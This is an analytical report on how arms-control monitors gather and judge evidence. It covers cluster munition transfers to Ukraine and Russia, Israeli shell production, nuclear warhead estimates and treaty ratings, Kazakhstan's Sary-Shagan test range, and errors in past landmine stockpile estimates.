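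The lettering is good evidence of who made the submunition but not of who fired it. North Korean troops were taking part in Russia's military operations, so the 2025 edition left open whether they had used their own ammunition or Russia had acquired it. The 2026 edition concluded that North Korea had transferred the munitions and Russia had used them, as Mines Action Canada (2026) reported in the coalition's press release. The release does not explain how the Monitor ruled out North Korean crews. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German version of the edition's main findings, adds that the timing of the deliveries is still unclear. Duds are unlikely to show when the deliveries took place, and they can't show how many shells North Korea sent.

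### American transfers to Ukraine

The editors could start tracing US transfers from the government's own announcements. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. Three were of 155mm artillery shells and two were of ATACMS, a ballistic missile that carries 950 submunitions in its older version and 300 in a longer-range one. Officials did not name the type in the last two announcements or in response to repeated requests. The United States has never disclosed the quantities.

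A state may also announce a transfer after making it. CNN reported in April 2024 that the United States had already sent the longer-range missiles in secret. The Cluster Munition Coalition dates the announcement of this transfer to April in its table of transfers but to March in the text below it, a small error in a chapter that is otherwise careful about dates.

Other evidence filled some of the gaps. Pictures of Ukrainian artillery units showed two models of shell with markings from American factories of the 1980s and 1990s. In July 2024, journalists at the German broadcaster NDR reported that the shells had come from a US Army depot at Miesau in western Germany and had crossed Germany and Poland. The route was arguably the most awkward fact in the affair, because Germany is a party to the convention.

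The Pentagon said that under 2.35 percent of the shells' submunitions fail to explode, but nobody outside the US government can check this because the Pentagon classified the tests behind the figure. Older data for the same submunitions shows a failure rate of 6 to 14 percent.

### The contract for Israeli shells

Israel's last known manufacturer of cluster munitions was IMI Systems, which the arms company Elbit bought in 2018. Israel set up a new state-owned arms company, Tomer, the same year. Elbit said in 2020 that it no longer made or sold the M999, a shell designed by IMI, or anything else that the convention bans. The US Army then adopted the M999 and renamed it the XM1208.

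On 29 September 2025 the Army gave Tomer a contract to make it. Neither government announced the deal. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) revealed it the following February, using an online federal contracts database. The Army had awarded the $210 million contract without competition, under a "public interest" exception. A reporter's request for the document justifying that exception was still unanswered when the article appeared.

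The contract record is more detailed than anything the United States released about its transfers to Ukraine. HigherGov's commercial copy, *Indefinite Delivery Contract W15QKN25D0031* (2025), shows that most of the work is to take place in Israel and that the Army can keep placing orders until September 2029, up to a total of $829.1 million. The price also covers "tdp americanization", which presumably means adapting the shell's technical data package for American factories. That would fit the 2026 edition's finding that the United States intends to produce cluster munitions again.

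The Monitor's 2025 edition, published two weeks before the contract, still described Israel as a country with no active production. But its pages on American weapons, drawing on US Army budget papers, reported that the Army had approved buying the M999 and was importing parts from Israel. In 2026 the Mines Action Canada release stated that Israel had resumed production. The contract proves that shells were ordered, not that any were finished, but the Army had already committed the money, so the statement did not go far beyond the record.

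The XM1208 may not be the sort of weapon the convention was meant to stop. It releases only nine submunitions, and the Army designed it to leave less than 1 percent of them unexploded. In 2025 the editors wrote only that American replacements of this kind "may" fall under the ban. Elbit's statement is some evidence that the ban applies, because it put the M999 among the prohibited weapons. But the company had a commercial reason to read the ban broadly, since The Intercept reported that Elbit had dropped the shell after investors in member countries objected.

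### Lebanon, Gaza and Iran

The 2026 edition did not confirm claims that Israel had used cluster munitions in Lebanon and that Israel or the United States had used them in Iran. Nicolo Scarpat, a policy researcher for the Monitor, said it could not independently verify these claims or similar ones about Palestine (The National, *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026). Some of these claims are weaker than others.

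The evidence from Lebanon is fairly strong. In November 2025 *The Guardian* published photographs of remnants from three wooded valleys in the south. According to the Open Source Munitions Portal (2025), an online archive of weapon photographs, six arms experts examined the photographs, which appeared to show two types of Israeli cluster munition. One remnant was part of a Ra'am Eitan guided missile. The portal's entry notes yellow diamonds painted on the outside, which mark a cluster munition, and other markings that suggest it was made in 2017. Remnants of the second type included a spent M999 shell, the model the US Army is now buying.

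The evidence from Lebanon includes more material from more places than the single North Korean dud, but the editors also had more to show, which partly explains the different conclusions. Korean lettering is enough to identify a North Korean product wherever it turns up, but a finding of use also needs a place, a date and a user. The editors probably could not verify use in Lebanon because they had only other people's photographs and could not confirm for themselves where the pieces had landed. Even so, "could not verify" probably understates how much the photographs show, particularly as there is no obvious explanation for spent Israeli munitions in those valleys except that Israel fired them.

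The claim about Gaza rested on much less evidence. At a meeting of the parties in September 2024, Palestine described injuries "similar to those caused by the cluster bombs". Different weapons can cause similar fragment wounds, and the statement, as quoted by the Cluster Munition Coalition, doesn't mention any remnants.

Handicap International lists the suspected user of cluster munitions in Iran as Israel "and/or" the United States. Israel has received American cluster munitions in the past, so even a clear photograph of an American submunition might not show which country's aircraft dropped it.

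The same edition confirmed that Iran used cluster munitions repeatedly in Israel in 2026. A year earlier, the editors had only an Israeli military allegation about one missile. In the 2026 war, they could confirm attacks on Israel, where journalists and investigators can reach many of the sites, but not the alleged attacks on Iran, which does not let outsiders investigate freely.

### Open and closed states

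How much the Monitor can learn depends heavily on a government's openness, as the two Koreas show. In June 2025, South Korea's defence ministry confirmed that a contractor had made cluster munitions the year before. It was replying to an information request from World Without War, a campaign group, and refused to name the types. No such request is possible in North Korea, where production came to light because soldiers recorded one of the country's submunitions that had failed to explode. The Cluster Munition Coalition does not know the full extent of China's exports, but Chinese submunitions have turned up in Iraq, Israel, Lebanon and Sudan. If a closed state makes these weapons and keeps them in its own depots, the Monitor may find no evidence of them.

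One state's disclosures can expose a more secretive partner. In 2021 Türkiye assured the convention's president in writing that it had not transferred cluster munitions since 2005 and did not intend to. In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress that Türkiye wanted to send its old stocks to Ukraine, which required American permission because the weapons were of American design. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) gives the quantities: 70 ATACMS missiles, 2,524 rockets and 47,000 artillery shells, containing more than ten million submunitions. The US government published exact numbers for Türkiye's weapons, although it had earlier withheld them for its own. The notice in the Congressional Record (2026) also names the companies that would handle the missiles, including the Turkish firm MKE. Turkish official sources had denied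 that MKE was involved, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*. Congress let its 15-day review period pass without objecting, and Ukraine's ambassador said that talks were continuing, but the documents establish only that a transfer was planned, not that it took place.

Democracies are not always transparent about these weapons. Press reports claimed that Greece planned to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through the Czech Republic, but the Monitor's editors could not confirm that it had. The Monitor added Ukraine to its list of producers only in 2026, based on newly reviewed evidence of a rocket test in 2019. The American cases came to light because rules require the government to notify Congress of arms transfers and to publish its contracts. Those rules leave the government some discretion. By 2025, for example, the Army no longer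 gave details in its budget papers of one of its programmes to replace older cluster shells.

Comparing countries by the number of findings against them is risky. The Monitor has a dated list of American transfers and no comparable list for China or Russia, but much of that difference comes from what each government publishes.

The record of use also depends on where the weapons land. Ukraine's authorities had recorded 5,974 cases of Russian cluster munition use by June 2025. Russian officials and state media made at least 25 allegations of Ukrainian attacks on Russian territory between August 2024 and July 2025, but the editors could not verify them. Ukrainian special forces had posted a video that appears to show one such attack, in the Kursk region. Russia may well have fired far more of these weapons, but the gap between the two records also reflects who can visit the strike sites.

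### What legal access could add

The cluster convention has no fact-finding missions, and the nearest model is the Mine Ban Treaty's. Even if the convention had copied that model, the suspected users and suppliers in these four cases would not have had to admit a mission, because none of them is a party. Lebanon and Germany are parties, so experts might at least have examined the Israeli remnants in Lebanon or traced the American shells' route across Germany.

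Official status alone would not improve the evidence much. When the UN human rights office looked into reports of Ukrainian cluster munition attacks on Horlivka, a city under Russian occupation, it could not verify all the incidents, but found that in some cases the images were consistent with cluster munitions. The Monitor could have reached the same conclusion from the same images.

A mission would not necessarily reach the impact site any sooner, either. If a government had started the mine treaty's 59-day procedure on the day of the Metula attack, the experts might have arrived on 2 May, in the same month as Human Rights Watch.

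A mission would be most useful in the depots where the weapons were stored and among the crews who fired them. In Russia, experts could look for delivery records showing the dates and quantities of the North Korean shells, and could ask who fired them. In Israel, they could check the lot code on the Ra'am Eitan fragment against army stock records, and in the United States they could ask what the last two packages for Ukraine contained. The Monitor can get this information only if a government publishes it or someone leaks it. A host could still resist, and two months is long enough to empty a depot, but it would be harder to silence everyone who had worked there because the mine treaty obliges the host to help the experts reach witnesses.

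## How does the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor judge arsenals it cannot inspect?

Outsiders can photograph the remnants of mines and cluster munitions, but nuclear warheads sit in guarded depots, silos and submarines, and no nuclear-armed state lets independent researchers count them. The Ban Monitor has no field network, and one would be of little use. Austria's foreign ministry funded the March 2026 edition, for which twelve people collected and analysed the data. Four of them work at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation that publishes estimates of the world's nuclear forces. The others include legal specialists, campaigners from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, and Pavel Podvig, who runs a website on Russia's nuclear forces. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2019* (2019) describes the work as based entirely on open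 sources.

### What the ratings mean

The researchers judge the conduct of 197 states each year against ten prohibitions in the TPNW. These cover developing or producing nuclear weapons, and possessing, testing, transferring, receiving, using or threatening to use them. They also cover helping or encouraging anyone to do any of this, seeking such help, and hosting another country's nuclear weapons.

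The Monitor calls a party or signatory "compliant" with a prohibition it respects and "non-compliant" with one it does not. For all other states, it uses "compatible" and "non-compatible", because a state cannot comply with a treaty it never accepted. "Of concern" means that developments point to a possible breach and deserve close watching. The 2019 edition used "compliance" for every state. The newer wording makes it clearer that France, for example, breaks no promise under the TPNW by keeping its warheads.

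The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor rated all 99 parties and signatories compliant for 2025. Of the 98 other states, it rated 53 compatible with every prohibition, 43 non-compatible with at least one, and two, Iran and Saudi Arabia, "of concern".

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor rated 197 states on ten prohibitions, and only 77 of the 1,970 ratings were non-compatible. The nine nuclear-armed states were each non-compatible for possession and for development, which accounts for 18 of these. Another seven ratings were for hosting and twelve for seeking or receiving help. The United States was non-compatible for transferring key weapon components and the United Kingdom for receiving them. The largest group, 38, was for assistance, encouragement or inducement. For 27 of the 43 non-compatible states, including Canada, Japan and Norway, this was their only non-compatible rating.

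Most of these ratings therefore depend on how the researchers interpret the treaty, and very little on secret information. The report gives a lot of space to warhead counts, which show whether arsenals are growing but make almost no difference to the ratings, because a single warhead is enough to break the ban on possession. Only Israel's possession rating needs outside evidence, because Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

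### Counting warheads from outside

FAS estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. Their armed forces could use 9,745 of these, and the other 2,442 were retired and waiting to be dismantled. Russia and the United States had about 86 percent of the total.

Analysts estimate the number of warheads mostly from objects that are larger and easier to see. Satellite images show silos, submarines in port and new fences around depots. Military parades and test launches reveal new missiles. Budget papers can reveal plans, as when Pentagon documents mentioned an "upcoming nuclear mission" at an air base in eastern England. Leaks sometimes help too. Much of what outsiders know about Israel's programme comes from photographs that a technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave to a British newspaper in 1986. The analysts then assign a number of warheads to each type of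 launcher, and compare the result with what the government has disclosed and with how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it could have produced.

The estimate for China, for example, depends heavily on how many warheads FAS assigns to each launcher. FAS estimates that China has 620 warheads: 240 for missiles in silos, 288 for mobile missiles on land, 72 for submarines and 20 for bombers.

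The figure for China's submarine warheads is the easiest to reconstruct. China operates six missile submarines with twelve launch tubes each, so one warhead per missile gives 72. FAS counts twelve of these as deployed, which matches the load of a single submarine on patrol. Outsiders can check the number of submarines fairly well, but they can't look inside the missiles, and two warheads per missile would double the total.

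Missiles in silos are harder to count. Commercial satellites can see the roughly 350 new silos China has built, but a closed silo looks much the same whether or not it contains a missile. The estimate therefore relies on the US Department of Defense, which assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new desert silo fields. If every new silo held a missile with one warhead, those silos alone would account for about 350 warheads, and China's total would be at least 730. The Pentagon has more information than the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), but it also has a stake in what the estimate shows. The Ban Monitor notes that governments now publish estimates of rivals' arsenals to justify enlarging their own.

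Some of China's mobile missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so even a perfect count of launchers would not show how many have a nuclear role. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and FAS thinks only 34 of the 620 warheads are now on or beside their launchers.

The published table gives no margin of error for any country. For China, the arithmetic above suggests that an error of 100 warheads is quite possible. The evidence that China's arsenal is growing is much stronger than the evidence for its exact size, since hundreds of new silos are hard to explain unless China intends to have more warheads. The Ban Monitor likewise recommends looking at trends over several years.

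The same caution applies to the world total, which fell by 144 in 2025, or just over 1 percent. The researchers attribute the fall entirely to Russia and the United States dismantling retired warheads. But Russia has never published figures for its stockpile, and the last official American figure for dismantlement, 69 warheads, was for 2023. The 2025 fall is therefore based on an assumption about how fast the two countries were dismantling warheads. The report's main table also lists 1,342 retired American warheads, while a later chapter gives 1,020, which is the figure for Russia. The table is probably right, because only 1,342 fits the American total.

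Good official data makes these estimates much better, but governments release less of it every year. The Biden administration declassified the size of the American stockpile in 2024, but the second Trump administration has not continued the practice. Britain no longer discloses how many warheads it deploys, and France announced in March 2026 that it would stop giving exact numbers. New START, which limited American and Russian deployed weapons and provided some transparency about them, expired on 5 February 2026. An old disclosure remains a useful starting point, but analysts must guess at the changes in each year since.

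### What counts as assistance

For the 38 states that fall foul of the ban on assistance, the evidence is mostly public and the difficulty is legal. The TPNW forbids parties to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it bans, but it doesn't define these words. The researchers read them as follows:

- **Assistance** must contribute significantly to a banned activity that is under way or close at hand, and the state must know that it would do so. The contribution need not be essential.
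- **Encouragement** means persuading or trying to persuade someone to carry out or continue a banned activity. It can consist of a policy document, and it lasts until the state clearly withdraws it or events overtake it. It counts even if nobody acts on it.
- **Inducement** means offering something in exchange for the banned activity.

Thirty-three of the 38 are "umbrella" states, which have no nuclear weapons but have arranged for a nuclear-armed ally to protect them with its own. They are the 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons, plus Australia, Japan, South Korea and Belarus. Four nuclear-armed states, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, are on the list for helping each other or their allies. The last is the Marshall Islands, where American test missiles land.

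The researchers sort the conduct of umbrella states into seven categories.

| Conduct in 2025 | Umbrella states | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing nuclear doctrine | 33 | Alliance strategies, summit declarations |
| Taking part in nuclear planning | 33 | Membership of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group |
| Providing military capabilities | 15 | Aircraft equipped to carry American bombs |
| Joining nuclear exercises | 13 | Official announcements, reports of participating aircraft |
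| Giving logistical or technical support | 6 | Services at bases that host nuclear weapons |
| Letting companies make key components | 5 | Company records |
| Owning shares in those companies | 4 | Annual reports |

Seventeen of the 33 states appear only in the first two rows. The Monitor did not need satellite imagery to find that Portugal had endorsed a NATO declaration calling nuclear deterrence "the cornerstone of Alliance security".

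Some of the other findings required more investigation. NATO said that 14 members joined its October 2025 nuclear exercise, Steadfast Noon, but did not name them. The researchers used open sources to identify 12 non-nuclear members that took part. In March 2025, Norwegian fighters escorted an American B-52 bomber over Oslo. The bomber can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, so the researchers could not tell whether the flight was a nuclear demonstration and did not count it against Norway.

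The Monitor reads the treaty more narrowly on threats. During the India-Pakistan crisis in spring 2025, Pakistan's ambassador to Russia said that his country would use "both conventional and nuclear" weapons if India cut off its water. The researchers did not rate this as a threat by Pakistan because they could not establish that anyone with the power to authorise a launch had endorsed it. They also reject some experts' view that nuclear deterrence is itself an unlawful threat. If they had accepted it, they would have rated all nine nuclear-armed states as not complying with the prohibition on threats as well.

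### Objections to the reading

NATO governments object mainly to being judged against the treaty at all. In a joint statement in December 2020, they said that the treaty would not change their legal obligations and did not contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. The Monitor's ratings are consistent with this position, because "non-compatible" means that a state would have to change its conduct if it joined the treaty, not that it is breaking the law.

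The Ban Monitor and NATO governments disagree less than they might appear to about whether an ally can join the treaty. Norway's government reviewed the treaty in 2018 and concluded that joining would conflict with its commitments as a NATO member. The Ban Monitor also finds that Norway's present policy conflicts with the treaty, but it maintains that a country could join and stay in NATO. The country would have to reject the use of nuclear weapons on its behalf, for example in a footnote to alliance documents, and withdraw from nuclear planning and exercises. NATO members have used such footnotes before. Whether the other allies would tolerate one on a policy they call a cornerstone is a political question.

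Allies also defend their seats in the Nuclear Planning Group as a way to influence the countries that own the weapons. The researchers reply that there is little evidence of such influence, and cite scholars who consider the group largely symbolic. But if the group merely approves what the big powers have already decided, a small member's attendance can hardly help those powers much, so the finding has to rest on encouragement, which does not require any effect.

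A lawyer could reasonably go further and object that the United States would probably have just as many warheads if Luxembourg had refused to endorse a summit declaration. The Ban Monitor answers that the treaty bans encouragement whether or not it has any effect. This is a fair reading of "encourage", particularly as the treaty adds "in any way", but it sets a very low threshold for a violation.

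Some findings look weak even by the researchers' own criteria. The table lists Australia for nuclear planning, although according to the accompanying text it has no formal consultations with the United States on the subject. The table also lists Spain for owning 4.08 percent of Airbus, which through a subsidiary owns half of the company that maintains France's submarine missiles. Spain's indirect stake is therefore about 2 percent, but the researchers' test requires a "significant or controlling" shareholding. Neither finding changes the country's overall rating, because both countries also endorse nuclear deterrence.

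The Monitor's interpretations of the treaty have no official standing, and a court or a meeting of the parties could read the treaty differently. Norwegian People's Aid takes sole responsibility for the interpretations, and audience members asked about their legal status at a 2019 launch event, according to *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* (2019), a summary by VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna.

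### Kazakhstan's missile range

The researchers had to judge both the law and the facts in the case of Kazakhstan, which is a party to the treaty and one of its most active supporters. Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, but it leases the Sary-Shagan test site to Russia, which has sometimes fired intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at it.

The first edition of the Ban Monitor, in 2018, rated Kazakhstan's compliance "uncertain". A year later the researchers changed the rating to "non-compliant" because the country hosted a site where a foreign power periodically tested missiles designed for nuclear warheads.

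On 11 April 2023, after the treaty had entered into force, Russia fired an ICBM from its Kapustin Yar range and announced that the training warhead had hit its target at Sary-Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Is Kazakhstan assisting Russia's nuclear-weapons programme?* (2023) argued that developing nuclear weapons includes test-launching the missiles that carry them, so a state that allows such a test on its territory assists development. Under this argument, allowing the site to be used for nuclear missiles breaches the treaty, but allowing conventional tests there does not. The researchers asked Kazakhstan whether it had approved the launch, had objected and been ignored, or had not known.

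Kazakhstan told a journalist that it was in full compliance because nobody had placed, tested or used a nuclear weapon, or an inseparable part of one, on its territory. Rosa Hernández (2023) reported this answer in *Russian ICBM Test Raises Questions for Kazakhstan* and noted that, under the lease, the two countries agree on test schedules every year. Kazakhstan therefore probably knew something about the test, though the lease doesn't prove that this launch was on the schedule. Podvig called the case "not an easy one". He said that Sary-Shagan is largely a missile defence site and that one can argue missile defence is allowed, but that an ICBM is very much a nuclear delivery system.

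Kazakhstan's defence is tenable if "nuclear weapon" means only the warhead. The Ban Monitor also counts the missile, which is probably the better reading for a purpose-built ICBM, since it has little military use without a nuclear warhead. No treaty body has ruled on the question.

Russia launched another ICBM from Kapustin Yar on 12 April 2024. The defence ministry's statement, quoted in Interfax's *ICBM test launch takes place from range in Astrakhan region* (2024), gave the launch site and purpose but not where the missile landed. *Topol-ME launch from Kapustin Yar to Sary-Shagan* (2024), on Podvig's website Russian strategic nuclear forces, identified the destination, which is in Kazakhstan, and plotted the missile's path. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's online profile *Kazakhstan* lists the country as compliant with nine of the treaty's prohibitions in 2024 and non-compliant with the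 ban on assistance. Kazakhstan nonetheless presided over the third meeting of the treaty's parties in March 2025.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor changed Kazakhstan's rating to fully compliant for 2025 because no Russian ICBM "appears" to have landed at Sary-Shagan that year. Without this change, the Monitor could not have found that all 99 parties and signatories complied.

Outsiders are more likely to notice an ICBM launch than a hidden store of landmines, because a launch is a large event, and Russia publicised the launches of both 2023 and 2024. The lack of a reported launch is therefore some evidence that none happened, but it is not conclusive. Russia has no duty to announce every test to the public, the Ban Monitor does not receive data from the American satellites that detect missile launches, and the researchers warned in 2023 that open-source launch data "may not be exhaustive".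 Sources also disagree about past tests. The researchers described the April 2023 launch as the first at Sary-Shagan in almost three years, but *Russian strategic nuclear forces* (2023) dated the last comparable test to November 2019, nearly three and a half years earlier.

The rating also improved without any known change in Kazakhstan's policy. Kazakhstan still leased out the site and, as far as outsiders know, had not asked Russia to stop. The apparent gap in launches may have had more to do with Russia's testing plans. Russia has been building a new test base in Siberia that could replace Sary-Shagan, though it does not seem to have used it yet. Meduza's *Russia test-fires ICBM toward Kamchatka* (2026) reported that Russia fired ICBMs in May and August 2026 at the Kura range, on its own Kamchatka peninsula. A single launch towards Sary-Shagan would presumably return Kazakhstan's rating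 to non-compliant.

The 2019 reasoning emphasized that Kazakhstan hosted a site for periodic tests, so a year without a launch might not have been enough to clear the country. The researchers now judge each year's conduct separately. This is easier to apply and arguably fairer to Kazakhstan, but "compliant" means only that nobody saw a breach that year. Kazakhstan could provide much stronger evidence of compliance by publishing the yearly test schedules or declaring that it will refuse ICBM tests.

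The researchers sometimes rate a state non-compatible without direct evidence that nuclear weapons are present. They gave Belarus this rating for hosting Russian nuclear weapons, although they could not confirm that any warheads were there. Both governments had announced the deployment, and satellite images showed new security features at a likely depot. They also rated the United Kingdom non-compatible when it was unclear whether American bombs had arrived at the air base being prepared for them. A government's consent to host weapons is easier to establish than their presence, and consent is a large part of what the treaty bans.

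### Where the report relies on inspectors

The most important factual question about the 188 states without nuclear weapons is whether any of them is secretly trying to build one. Twelve people reading open sources could not answer that, so the Ban Monitor depends for this on state verification through the IAEA's safeguards.

These checks vary in strength. By the end of 2025, 138 of the 188 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared work. Another 46 had only the safeguards agreement, and Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan had no agreement in force. A Small Quantities Protocol suspended some of the usual requirements for 101 states with little or no nuclear material.

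Ten states have nuclear facilities but no Additional Protocol in force, a gap that matters more there than in a state without such facilities, such as Tuvalu. Of the ten, Malaysia and Venezuela are parties to the TPNW, and Algeria and Brazil are signatories. The researchers rate all four compliant with the ban on development. There is no particular reason to doubt these ratings, but they have less inspection behind them than the same rating for a state such as South Africa, which has accepted the protocol.

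Iran and Saudi Arabia are also among the ten, which may help explain why they are the only states of concern. Saudi Arabia's capabilities are far behind Iran's, but its crown prince has long said it would acquire nuclear weapons if Iran did. South Korea's foreign minister said in February 2025 that nuclear armament was "not off the table", and the country has a much more advanced nuclear industry, but the Monitor lists it only as a national debate to watch. South Korea has an Additional Protocol in force, so inspectors would have a better chance of noticing if the debate turned into a programme.

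Monitoring the ban on testing similarly depends on official instruments. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network's head said it can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these events were far too weak for it to determine their cause. The Ban Monitor's finding that nobody tested a nuclear weapon in 2025 has the same limit.

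Safeguards reveal very little about the nuclear-armed states, so the Ban Monitor has to rely on the FAS estimates there, which are far less precise than safeguards data. Just before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. No outside group could have produced such a figure from satellite images. The agency then lost access to the material, and in March 2026 the Ban Monitor was still citing the pre-strike estimate.

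## How often have findings about governments been wrong, and do the errors lean one way?

An outside monitor can accuse a government wrongly, miss a violation or get a quantity wrong. The Landmine Monitor has the longest record of the three monitors, and its largest known errors are estimates of secret stockpiles. Most of the estimates that governments later corrected were too high. Proven false accusations are much harder to find. The editors are slow to accuse, particularly when the suspect is a party to the treaty, so they are more likely to miss a violation than to report a false one.

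These cases can't give an error rate, which would require an audit that followed every accusation to its outcome. Landmine Monitor (2014) annotated its 1999 findings to show 15 years of progress in banning mines, rather than to check whether the findings had been right.

### China's 110 million mines

In its first edition, Landmine Monitor (1999) estimated that 108 countries held more than 250 million antipersonnel mines, including 110 million in China. The editors thought the usual world total of 100 million was "dramatically low".

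Landmine Monitor's 2018 country profile, *China*, traces the figure of 110 million Chinese mines to interviews with officials from other governments who had taken part in arms talks in 1995 and 1996. Landmine Monitor reported in its 2000 edition that several experts found the figure plausible, and that perhaps 100 million of the mines were of a single model, the Type 72. China called the figure "exaggerated" but would not give one of its own.

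The editors had some reason to doubt the number from the start. Their 1999 edition also cited an American estimate that the world had produced at least 190 million antipersonnel mines between 1968 and 1993. China's stock would have equalled 58 percent of that, although China had also exported mines widely and laid an estimated 10 million along its borders. The world's stockpiles would have exceeded the estimated production of those 25 years, even without the tens of millions of mines already in the ground. The two estimates are hard to reconcile but not strictly contradictory, since depots hold older mines and the US Army called its production figures rough and very conservative.

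The editors marked the Chinese figure as an estimate and printed it with a question mark in one table. Other writers left out these caveats. The Carnegie Endowment (2000), an American research institute, stated that China "possesses 110 million landmines".

The number went uncorrected for 15 years. On 24 June 2014, during a treaty conference in Mozambique, an official from China's foreign ministry and a colonel from its defence ministry told the Monitor that China had fewer than five million antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor (2014) reported the correction near the start of the edition.

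No outsider has confirmed the new figure either. In Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2022), a later profile of China, the editors wrote that they did not know whether the figure was still accurate, because China had provided no further information on quantities or types. China's other reports do little to clarify it. According to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025), China reported destroying 563 mines in 2024 but did not specify how many were antipersonnel mines.

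The editors also don't know how China counted its mines. Some antipersonnel mines are packed in canisters that scatter them over an area, and China may have counted each canister as one mine. A canister in Belarus's stockpile holds 144 mines. If China had 100,000 canisters of that size and counted each as one mine, its total would leave out more than 14 million mines.

China's statements about how many mines it has destroyed are also hard to reconcile. In 1999 it reported destroying over 1.7 million old mines "in recent years", but in 2014 it put the total for the previous two decades at "several hundred thousand". Both can be true only if China destroyed most of the 1.7 million before 1994.

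Still, the new figure is probably much closer to the truth than the old one. If China had 110 million mines in 1999 and fewer than five million in 2014, it must have destroyed about 19,000 a day for 15 years. Belarus's purpose-built destruction plant had a planned capacity of 8,500 a day, and all the parties to the treaty together had destroyed just over 48 million mines by 2014. China would have had strong reason to announce such an effort. The Chinese officials may have understated the stock, but the case for anything near 110 million depends on what foreign officials and other experts believed in the 1990s.

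If the new figure for China's stock is roughly right, the editors were also wrong to dismiss the usual world total of 100 million. That correction alone lowers their own total from 250 million to about 145 million, and later disclosures by Russia and Belarus bring it even closer to the usual one.

### How much of the fall was disarmament?

Landmine Monitor (2006) estimated that non-parties held over 160 million antipersonnel mines. By 2014 the estimate was below 50 million. The five largest stocks account for nearly all the change.

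| Non-party | Estimate in 2006 (millions) | Estimate in 2014 (millions) | Change (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 110 | under 5 | about −105 |
| Russia | 26.5 | 26.5 | 0 |
| United States | 10.4 | 3 | −7.4 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| India | 4–5 | 4–5 | 0 |

China accounts for about 93 percent of the fall in this table, and destruction explains very little of China's share. Even the 1.7 million mines China reported destroying in 1999 are less than 2 percent of the 105 million.

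The United States accounts for the other 7 percent. Its figure of 10.4 million dated from 2002. In June 2014 the Pentagon announced an "active stockpile" of just over three million. The United States had been destroying mines, but the announcement doesn't show how many of the missing 7.4 million it had destroyed and how many it had stopped counting as active. Even if it had destroyed all of them, and China's 1.7 million were included, destruction would explain only about 8 percent of the fall.

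This correction is easily mistaken for disarmament. The World Economic Forum's *Two decades later and illegal landmines are still stockpiled* (2019) described the world's 50 million stockpiled mines as much reduced from 160 million before the treaty took effect in 1999. The estimate for 1999 was actually more than 250 million, and the 160 million was a later figure for non-parties alone. The editors may have encouraged the mistake in 2014, when they explained that China's stock was smaller than previously believed but also called the new figure "a great reduction".

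### Russia and other secretive states

Russia's figure fell partly because Russia destroyed mines and partly because the first estimate was too high. In 1999 the editors estimated that Russia had 60 to 70 million mines. In 2005 Russia disclosed a total of 26.5 million, according to a news release published that November on DefenceTalk, a military news site.

Russian officials announced in 2002 that they had destroyed 16.8 million mines in six years, according to the introduction to Skotnikov's *Landmine Eradication* (2004), a speech by a Russian ambassador. Adding those mines back gives a stock of about 43 million in the mid-1990s. Unless Russia got rid of many more between 2002 and 2005, the 1999 estimate was at least 17 million too high. Landmine Monitor also seems to have missed most of the destruction while it was going on. Its fact sheet *Global stockpiles of antipersonnel mines*, from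 about the end of 2000, credited Russia with destroying fewer than a million.

The 26.5 million figure is now out of date as well. Russia planned to destroy 23.5 million of those mines by 2015, yet the 2019 world total of 50 million still included them. If Russia carried out its plan, nearly half of that total no longer existed. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, and an old official number can remain in use for years because nobody has a newer one.

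The editors themselves overestimated Belarus's stockpile. The government acknowledged having "millions" of mines and put the cost of destroying them in the "tens of millions". From that cost, the editors concluded that Belarus probably had tens of millions of mines, although cost is a poor guide to number when some types are much harder to destroy than others. Landmine Monitor (2000) lowered the estimate to between 10 and 15 million, and Belarus then gave a figure of 4.5 million.

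The estimate of South Korea's stock fell from two million to 407,800 when the government first reported a total in 2006. The editors had estimated Pakistan's stock in the hundreds of thousands, but raised this to at least six million after talking to Pakistani officials.

If the later figures are right, four of these five estimates, including China's, were too high. The high numbers suited a campaign that wanted governments to destroy their stockpiles, and the 1999 edition used its world total to call for "a major effort" to do so. But campaigners did not invent most of them. South Korean officials had indicated a stock of two million, and foreign officials supplied the figure for China. Officials negotiating with a secretive rival may well assume the worst about its arsenal, and the Monitor repeated their figures. India's estimate of four to five million deserves similar caution because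 it also came from foreign government sources and did not change between 1999 and 2019.

### Accusations and denials

The most serious accusation in Landmine Monitor's 1999 edition was that Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal had laid antipersonnel mines in 1998, after signing the treaty. The case against Angola was strong, because one of its researchers had seen new mine-laying there.

The editors wrote in one place that all three governments had "apparently" used mines and in another that this "seems certain". Human Rights Watch (1999), which edited and produced the report, dropped both qualifications in its press release.

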